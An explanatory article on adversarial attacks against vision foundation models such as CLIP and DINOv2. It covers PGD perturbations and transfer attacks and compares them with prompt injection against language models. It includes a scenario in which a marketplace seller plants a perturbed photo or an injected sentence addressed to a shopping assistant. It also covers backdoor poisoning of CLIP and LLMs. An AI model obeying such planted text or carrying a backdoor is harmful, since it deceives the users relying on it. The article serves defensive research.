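# Adversarial attacks on vision foundation models, and how the threat differs from that to language models

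## Vision foundation models and adversarial perturbations

A vision foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad collection of images, which other developers reuse for many tasks, often unchanged. CLIP, from OpenAI, and DINOv2 and SAM, both from Meta, are among the best known. These models process images in photo search, medical image analysis, robotics and chatbots that accept pictures. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input computed to make a model err. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained a photograph classifier on top of a small DINOv2 model. The classifier was 96.3% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% when they shifted the colour values in each photograph by about 2.5 levels on a scale of 255, too little for a viewer to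 notice. They computed these changes from DINOv2 alone, without using the classifier.

### Encoders, heads and embeddings

That classifier had two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, also called the backbone, was DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. The head was a much smaller network that turned the embedding into an answer, here the name of an object. If f is the encoder and g is the head, the classifier's output for an image x is g(f(x)).

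Pulfer and colleagues froze the encoder, keeping the weights Meta had released while they trained the head. Developers like this arrangement because it saves computation, since the image goes through the large network once and several small heads can use the result. But each head gets its information about the image only through f(x), so damage to the embedding reaches every head.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, as are SAM's encoder and some versions of CLIP's image encoder. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels on a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. With 14-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image yields 256 patches of 588 colour values each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, to which the network adds a second vector that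 encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. A stack of layers then updates every vector with information from all the others, so a change in one corner of the image can affect the whole output.

The model outputs one patch token for each patch, describing that region in its context, and the class token, which summarizes the image. In the small DINOv2 model, each token is a list of 384 numbers. A classification head commonly uses the class token. A head for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, needs the patch tokens as well.

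### What the encoders learn from

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to match images with their captions. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, which gave about a billion possible image-text pairings. The similarity of each pairing was measured by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training raised this cosine similarity for the genuine pairs and lowered it for the rest. Images and texts therefore share one embedding space, so CLIP can classify a photograph without further training. The user embeds the candidate labels as text and picks the one closest to the photograph's embedding, a procedure called zero-shot classification.

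Google's SigLIP uses the same kind of data as CLIP but a different loss. It treats each image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, while CLIP's loss compares a pair with the other pairs in its batch. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the model's successor on a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts. They also added captioning and some objectives borrowed from the DINO models.

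DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without captions or labels. Training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Given a small crop of an image, the student is trained to match the teacher's output for a larger crop. It is also trained to reproduce the teacher's features for patches hidden from it, which gives the patch tokens their detail. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) scaled the method from 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion. The training data included 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion on Instagram. With its encoder frozen, DINOv3 outperformed specialised systems at detecting and segmenting objects.

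SAM (Segment Anything Model) outlines objects on request. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes an image encoder, a prompt encoder that handles a user's click or box, and a lightweight decoder that combines the two into a mask. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, extended the prompts to short phrases such as "yellow school bus", for which the model finds every matching object. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) points out that SAM 3's encoder processes each image once and that its features do not depend on the prompt. The families of vision foundation models now overlap, as SAM 3 is built on Perception Encoder, which Siméoni and colleagues list among the models trained on image-text pairs.

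### Joining an encoder to a language model

A text-only language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up one learned vector for each. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma models, which SigLIP 2 also uses, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The model accepts no input between two tokens, so an attacker can alter a text only by swapping, adding or deleting whole tokens.

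*LatentLens* (2026) describes the usual vision-language model as a vision encoder joined to a language model by a connector. The connector, often a single linear layer or a small network, maps the encoder's output into the space of the language model's word vectors. In the simplest version, only the connector is trained. The language model processes a single sequence that contains both word vectors and vectors from the image, called visual tokens. A visual token need not match the vector of any word, and it changes continuously as the pixels change.

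According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the SigLIP encoder in the Gemma 3 models has about 417 million parameters and divides an 896 by 896 image into 4,096 patches. The model then averages over neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, which a linear layer passes to the language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network to merge each two-by-two block of features into one token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers started from the published SigLIP 2 weights and continued training, so an attacker who downloads SigLIP 2 has an encoder closely related, but not identical, to the one in Qwen3-VL.

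Reuse of this kind is common, in part because one family of encoders performs well. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked combinations of encoder and language model, and those using versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places. The exceptions are "native" models such as Fuyu, EVE and NEO, described in *From Pixels to Words* (2026), which feed image patches directly to the language model and so have no separate vision encoder to reuse or attack.

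### Budgets, goals and access

An attack on an image adds a perturbation δ to the original x, and researchers limit the size of δ. Usually, no colour value may change by more than the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Pulfer and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. This is a very small change to any one value, but all 150,528 can change at once, independently. Each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted images has about 185,000 digits. Trying them at random is hopeless, so a useful attack needs some guide to which combinations matter.

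In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause a particular one, such as the label "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus. For an encoder without a head, an untargeted attack pushes the embedding far from its original position, and a targeted attack pulls it towards a chosen point, such as the embedding of another picture. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. The criteria vary a good deal, so rates from two studies are comparable only if both define success in the same way.

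Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, must either send the model many queries and study its replies or work on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target. An attack computed on a surrogate and then used on a different model is called a transfer attack. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, consider transfer the more practical black-box method because it avoids many costly and suspicious queries. Many deployed systems fall between white-box and black-box. A company may keep its head or language model private while its encoder can be downloaded publicly. The attack on the DINOv2 classifier was of this intermediate kind, since the attacker had full access to the encoder but did not use the head.

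Most perturbations are computed for one image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works when added to many images, including ones the attacker did not have when computing it. The attacker does the heavy computation once and then only has to add δ to each new image.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a perturbation with white-box access is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark for testing defences. It repeats one update:

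$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. For each colour value, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 rates. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

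If a pixel's red value is 120 and the attacker has a budget of 8 levels, the value can range from 112 to 128. With a step of 2 and a gradient of +0.0004, the value rises to 122, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign stays positive for three more steps, the value reaches 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. The attacker updates every other value in the image in the same way at the same time, and recomputes the gradient after each step because the network responds differently to the altered image. Steps can be smaller than one level, but an image file stores whole levels, so Pulfer and colleagues rounded their images, saved them as PNG files and reloaded them before measuring accuracy.

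The attacker can use the same update for other goals by changing the loss. For a targeted attack, y becomes the desired wrong answer and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. To attack an encoder alone, Pulfer and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered image, and stepped in the direction that lowers it. This needs no label or head, and when the encoder is part of a vision-language model, it saves most of the computation because the language model doesn't have to run.

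### Measuring how visible a change is

A budget caps the largest change to any one value but leaves open how many values change by that much. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures the overall size of the change:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the values of the two images, measured in levels. PSNR is expressed in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a smaller change. At 40 dB the MSE is 255² divided by 10,000, or about 6.5, and its square root is 2.55 levels, which is the size of the change that defeated the DINOv2 classifier. If every value in an image moved by the full 8 levels, the PSNR would be only about 30 dB. A target of 40 dB on top of a budget of 8/255 is therefore noticeably stricter than the budget alone.

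Neither number measures what people perceive. A change of eight levels may be visible as faint grain in a clear sky but invisible in foliage. Mądry and colleagues used the per-value budget, but called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

### Where the idea came from

People had been evading spam filters and simpler classifiers for years when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample on every network they tried. Two of their findings bear directly on today's encoders. First, they trained a car detector on the final features of a network with about a billion parameters, which had learned without labels from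 YouTube images. They left the network itself unchanged, much as a head is trained on a frozen encoder today, and small perturbations made the detector miss cars. Second, adversarial examples transferred between networks. Images of handwritten digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with a different number of units, while random noise 1.5 times as strong caused no errors.

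In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this slow search with the "fast gradient sign method", a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which is equivalent to one PGD update. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, a step equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label it gave a photograph. They attributed the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that a single pattern could fool a classifier on most natural images and also worked on other networks.

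Repeated gradient steps were already in use in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), was hard to improve on. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker relying on gradients would not do much better, though they allowed that isolated stronger examples might exist, and they tested only small images of digits and everyday objects. They also trained networks on PGD examples as a defence. Their best network on the everyday objects kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack tested and 64% against transfer attacks.

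## How the threat models for image and text systems are defined

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. For example, the 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported holds against an attacker who follows gradients and stays within a fixed perturbation budget. An attacker who could cover half the picture might succeed far more often. Researchers usually assume different threat models when they attack image encoders than when they attack language models, so comparing success rates across the two fields means little without also comparing the threat models.

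### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for these assumptions. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides AI systems into predictive ones, which give an input a label or a number, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, which are systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions.

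An attacker can try to make a predictive system unavailable, make its output wrong, or extract private information about its training data or weights. Attackers use adversarial perturbations to make the output wrong, and Vassilev and colleagues call altering a finished model's input in this way "evasion". For generative systems, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets a system to produce output that its owner has tried to block.

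They also describe two classes of attack on generative systems. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user and types the harmful input. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the model processes while working for someone else. Injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands typed into a web form.

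A taxonomy can define terms and specify which abilities each attack requires, but it cannot establish how often an attack succeeds or whether anyone outside a laboratory attempts it. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated many of the listed evasion attacks only in research settings, and that results in the field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods. They deliberately do not address how an organisation should act on the evidence.

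The distinction between predictive and generative systems also differs from the distinction between image and text systems. A spam filter processes text but is predictive. CLIP is predictive when it classifies photographs, but the same encoder can be part of a generative chatbot.

### Image and text attackers compared

The usual attack on a vision encoder and the usual attacks on a text-only language model differ in these respects:

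| | Vision encoder | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of input | Pixel values, which the attacker can change in very small steps | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which the attacker can swap, add or delete |
| Limit on the attacker | The image must stay close to an original, for example within 8/255 | Often none: any text at all |
| Who supplies the input | Someone who uploads or posts an image | The user, or a third party whose document the model processes |
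| Who is deceived | People who rely on the system's answer | Nobody, if the user is the attacker; the user, if a third party planted the text |
| Attacker's knowledge | The weights of a public encoder, but often not those of the target | Anything from full weights to the ability to send messages |
| Goal | Misperception: the system treats the image as showing something else | Making the model follow unwanted instructions or produce forbidden output |
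| Could a person notice? | Rarely, by looking at the image | Usually, by reading the text, if anyone reads it |
| Role of public components | A perturbation computed on one public encoder may work on many systems | A text computed on a public model may work on others; a handwritten attack needs no public model |

In image experiments, keeping the altered image close to the original lets researchers assume that the correct label has not changed. If a photograph shows a bus, every image whose pixel values are within 8 levels of it also shows a bus, so researchers can count any change in the model's label as an error without asking a person to check. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. A small edit to text can change its meaning, as deleting "not" can reverse a sentence, so researchers who attack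 text classifiers have to check separately that the meaning has survived. Many attacks on chatbots have no original, because the attacker writes the message from scratch.

Who is deceived is less simple for images than the table suggests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes three parties: an adversary who controls the image, a model that processes it, and an observer who views the exchange. The attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the adversary and the observer sees what the adversary wants them to see. For example, an adversary spreading a false story needs the observer to see an ordinary news picture, while one trying to get banned content past a moderation filter needs the model to miss the content but the observer to recognise it.

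Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary does not know the target's weights but has full access to one or more public encoders. Vassilev and colleagues call partial knowledge of the target "gray-box". For text, a handwritten prompt requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Text attacks can also be computed, though they are harder to produce than image perturbations, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some strings computed on downloadable language models also work on closed ones. Reuse therefore spreads weaknesses in both fields. However, an attacker who wants a faint perturbation needs a surrogate or many queries, while someone can write an instruction in plain English without either.

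The difference in goals limits what each attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker who can show the observer one picture while the model receives another. This attacker can easily make a model name the wrong person in a photograph. But if the model has access to current news, swapping the picture cannot make it answer "who died today?" with the name of a living billionaire, because the honest answer would not include that name whatever the picture showed. To get that name, the attacker must also choose the question. For example, the observer might see a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death and take the question "who is it?" to be about the dead person. The model receives only a portrait and truthfully names the person in it.

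Misperception changes the input a model responds to, whereas an injected instruction can change the task itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and disregard planted instructions, but neither helps when the request is harmless and the model answers honestly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such defences are irrelevant to their attack and that the encoder has to become more robust.

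People can find a planted instruction by reading the text, although attackers can put it in a part of a document that readers don't normally see. Strings computed by an algorithm often look like gibberish, which a filter can search for. A perturbed photograph has no readable sign of the attack. A viewer could find the perturbation by subtracting the original image from the perturbed one, but viewers seldom have the original.

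### One shop assistant, two attackers

Suppose an online marketplace has an assistant that compares listings and recommends one. A seller with a cheap watch wants it to come first.

If the assistant judges products by their photographs, the seller can take an accurate photograph of the watch and choose a target, such as a picture of a more expensive model. The seller then downloads a public encoder and computes a perturbation that moves the photograph's embedding towards the target's. If the perturbation transfers, the assistant praises the build quality of the expensive watch, while shoppers see the cheap one. Zhang and colleagues class this as commercial fraud and tried a version with luxury watches on commercial assistants. In their threat model, the observer is an auditor who may inspect the listing later, so the picture has to look like a routine upload.

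The perturbation deceives only the assistant. The seller could also fool the assistant without any computation by uploading a photograph of the better watch, but that would show every buyer a false picture, and the first customer to open the parcel would have proof of the deception.

If the assistant reads only the product description, the seller has no original that the text must stay close to. The seller could lie about the watch's movement or materials, which is ordinary fraud and involves no attack on the model. The seller could also use an indirect prompt injection, a sentence in the description addressed to the assistant rather than the buyer. This requires no surrogate model or gradients, only a listing that the assistant will process.

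A perturbed photograph can change how the watch is judged, but the seller can't readily use it to tell the assistant to ignore the competing listings. The seller can attempt that with an injected instruction, and can also try to extract private data if the assistant has access to a customer's messages or account. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations of such leaks from other systems connected to language models. However, the marketplace can search descriptions for sentences that address the assistant, and any it finds are plain evidence of intent, whereas a seller with a doctored photograph can blame the camera or the compression software.

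### When the change has to be small

The photo attack makes the small-change rule look natural. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that it seldom was. They defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles something else, and sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker is handed an input and must change it without any person being able to tell. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling case.
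- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker is handed an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers want to see the fight and will put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker can supply anything that looks ordinary. A person banned from a building may wear any disguise that gets past both the face-recognition cameras and the guards.
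- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker can supply anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or a working piece of malware.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker can supply anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Well over fifty papers on defences had adopted roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a fixed budget. Many justified these rules on security grounds. Gilmer and colleagues examined the usual examples and found a simpler attack for each. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also argued that the budget is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it changes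 many colour values by large amounts and so exceeds most budgets.

To show how little protection a budget might give, they tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had defended, which was the best defence of its kind at the time. They altered only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels near it unchanged. Any person could still read the digit, but the defence failed on every image. In a second test, they drew a randomly oriented line across each image, without using the network's weights or training data. The network made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

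In a separate passage of the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow partly disagreed, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and carry them over to other models. Small perturbations found by following gradients score high on all three counts. Goodfellow also defended work on them as basic research into how networks behave, whatever its immediate use in security. Researchers had hoped that a solution to this simplified problem would carry over to harder ones, but Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences optimised the budgeted measure directly and didn't protect against other kinds of change.

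Later evidence from the field mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless argue that invisibility matters in some attacks on chatbots. People ask an assistant whether a news photograph is real or which product is better, and they assume it has processed the same picture they see. A visibly doctored picture would warn them, so the attack works only if they don't notice the change.

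This is a change since 2018, but it doesn't fully restore the old rule. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' threat model choose the source picture themselves, and the viewer usually has no clean copy for comparison. Slight grain wouldn't give the attack away if it looked like poor compression. These attackers need what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input, which is easier to make than an indistinguishable one. The requirement is stricter if the attacker alters a famous press photograph, since anyone can look up the original. For evading a moderation filter, it is looser than in either case, because even obvious changes are acceptable as long as the banned content remains recognisable.

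For text, the same reasoning leads to an even looser rule. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a filter needs the reader to understand the message, so the change can't be too large. When a user tries to make a chatbot break its rules, no other person has to read the prompt, so its length or oddity matters only if a filter checks for it.

A small budget therefore strengthens an attack result but weakens a defence result. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attacker with more freedom can always do what a more restricted attacker does. An encoder that fails at 8/255 also fails against anyone who may change the image more, but a defence that holds at 8/255 gives no assurance against someone who crops the picture or draws a line through it.

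### Attacks on the training data

Attackers can also poison a model's training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that, like CLIP, learn by matching images with captions. In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds examples so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen input. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Earlier attacks usually required access to a curated dataset, which is hard to get, but Carlini and Terzis showed that these attacks also work on the uncurated data that such models use. Publishers often distribute these datasets as lists of links, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked domains and replace the pictures. The poisoned pairs change the trigger's position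 in the embedding space, so classifiers later built on the encoder can pick up the false association. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), Carlini and Terzis needed to poison less than 0.1% of the training data. In a dataset the size of CLIP's, 0.1% would be 400,000 pairs, which sounds like a lot of work for an attacker.

However, the percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the model from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same. Since the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, the poisoned share needed fell by roughly that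 factor. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Developers of language models can therefore no longer count on the volume of data to dilute an attacker's contribution. The experiments didn't cover image-text training, so it remains open whether poisoning a model like CLIP would really take 400,000 pairs. In either medium, the trigger doesn't have to be a small perturbation when the model is in use. It can be a visible patch or an ordinary phrase, because the model has learned to respond to it.

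### Where the two threat models overlap

A vision-language model is open to attacks through both images and text. An attacker can alter an image so that the vision encoder misrepresents it, or supply text that the language model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adding a second type of input doesn't by itself make a model more robust. Attacks on one input can succeed even when the other is intact and contains the right information, and researchers have also built attacks that alter both at once. Adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues used, may require too much computation as the number of input combinations grows.

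The NIST categories fit these models awkwardly. The perturbed watch photograph is evasion in the ordinary sense, since someone has altered an input to make a trained model err. But Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only among attacks on predictive systems, and an assistant that writes recommendations is generative. The nearest generative category is indirect prompt injection, because the seller controls material that the assistant processes for someone else. Yet the photograph contains no instruction, and the defences recommended for that category are methods for separating instructions from data, which do not prevent a model from misreading a picture.

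Images can carry instructions too. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their attack from earlier ones that placed instructions in images or used computed perturbations to make a model break its rules. The simplest case needs no perturbation, because many vision-language models can read writing in a picture. If the seller's photograph includes a card with a sentence addressed to the assistant, that sentence can influence the assistant as one in the description would. The seller needs no surrogate encoder, but a shopper who looks closely can read the card. A filter that checks only the listing's text field will miss the sentence because it appears only in the image.

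## Theories of why small pixel changes have large effects

A perturbation of a few colour levels contains nothing a person can read, unlike a card with writing on it, so it is less obvious why it changes a model's output. Researchers have looked for the cause in how small changes add up over many inputs, the number of pixels, the training data, and how networks store what they have learned.

### The linear argument

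Goodfellow and colleagues started with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score changes by w·η. With a budget of ε per value, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of the n values then adds ε times the absolute size of its weight:

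$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \epsilon} w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here m is the average absolute weight. The budget stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total grows with n.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model computes a score from these values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using weights with an average absolute size of 0.001. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing one value with an average weight moves the score by at most about 0.00003. Changing every value by the full amount, each in the direction that raises the score, moves it by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7.

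Now suppose that every value still changes by 8/255, but a coin toss decides each sign. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If all the weights have the same absolute size, this comes to 0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 388. (If the weights vary in size, the factor is somewhat smaller.)

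In a classifier that uses the standard logistic function to convert scores to probabilities, a score of 2.2 means 90% confidence. Changes whose signs are chosen by coin toss leave the confidence at 90%, while an attacker who lowers the score by 4.7 reduces it to about 7%. Every value changes by the same amount in both images, and only the signs of the changes differ. A developer can therefore find a model perfectly stable under random noise and still learn almost nothing about how it would fare against an attacker.

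Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, which left the digits legible. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them under attack. Neural networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error rate to 18%.

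An image encoder is not linear, so the linear account has to use the gradient at a particular image in place of the weights. The resulting estimate holds only while the gradient stays roughly the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined this assumption in networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. It found that the original and adversarial images lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account.

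That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that the average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, however it was trained. But their test let each pixel change by only 0.5% of the range, little more than one colour level. With a budget of 8/255, the gradient can change more, which is why PGD recomputes it at each step.

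### The number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the average size of weights falls as the number of inputs grows. Developers usually begin training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that signals keep a steady strength as they pass through the layers. The largest shift an attacker can cause is then proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. An image with four times as many pixels therefore allows twice the shift, rather than the four times it would allow if weights kept the same average size.

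Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √d in a broad class of networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that vision transformers and many other networks use. It also relies on statistics of random weights that no longer hold after training, so they tested the prediction by experiment. They enlarged images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network on each version. The networks were about equally accurate at every size, but vulnerability rose with the number of pixels. Copied pixels add no information, so the content of the images is unlikely to explain the increase. When they trained on PGD examples, the dependence on size weakened and eventually vanished,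 but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

Another argument from dimension is geometric and applies to any classifier. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the points in a region that fills less than half the space lie close to its edge, so a small step takes almost any image out of its class. Proofs of this kind assume that the images in each class are spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real images are not spread this way. They fitted a box around the images of each class, and its volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. With their figures, a well-known lower bound on the chance of a successful attack falls below zero and so guarantees nothing. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already concluded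 that this geometric effect could not be the only reason classifiers are vulnerable, and that more robust ones might still be possible.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier as image resolution rose. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. One design was a frozen CLIP encoder with a small trained head. On the seed pictures, the root-mean-square size of a perturbation that was enough to overturn 90% of this model's correct answers fell from about a third of a colour level at 64 pixels to about a tenth at 400, which is finer than the whole-level steps an image file can store. Targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose.

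CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder's input was always the same size. The scaling of initial weights therefore can't explain the CLIP result by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the geometry of the images a model assigns to a class, instead of the geometry of real images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until CLIP gave the image a high similarity to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". They estimated that the resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A string of gibberish gave much the same result as a meaningful text.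 A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, which would explain why a small change to any picture can give it any label.

This theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks trained on small photographs, although even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. However, the high dimension is partly another measurement of the short distance it is meant to explain. If a noise image needs only a tiny change for the network to classify it as a bedroom, the collected images are still mostly noise, and noise varies in every direction.

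### Useful patterns that people cannot see

High dimension alone does not explain why a perturbation computed on one network would fool another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for both this transfer and the large effect of small pixel changes. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and ordinary training leads a network to use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

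They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

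A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on unmodified images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with that label within the perturbation budget. The features a person would recognize, such as an animal's ears and tail, stay the same.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information by deliberately mislabelling a training set. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The network had learned to recognise real cats from perturbed pictures of other things, and it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

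The perturbations might have added slight visible traces of the new class. A stricter version of the experiment addressed this by giving every picture of one class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would learn to be systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, and 64.4% on a set of larger photographs. This is strong evidence that perturbations can contain patterns that help classify normal images.

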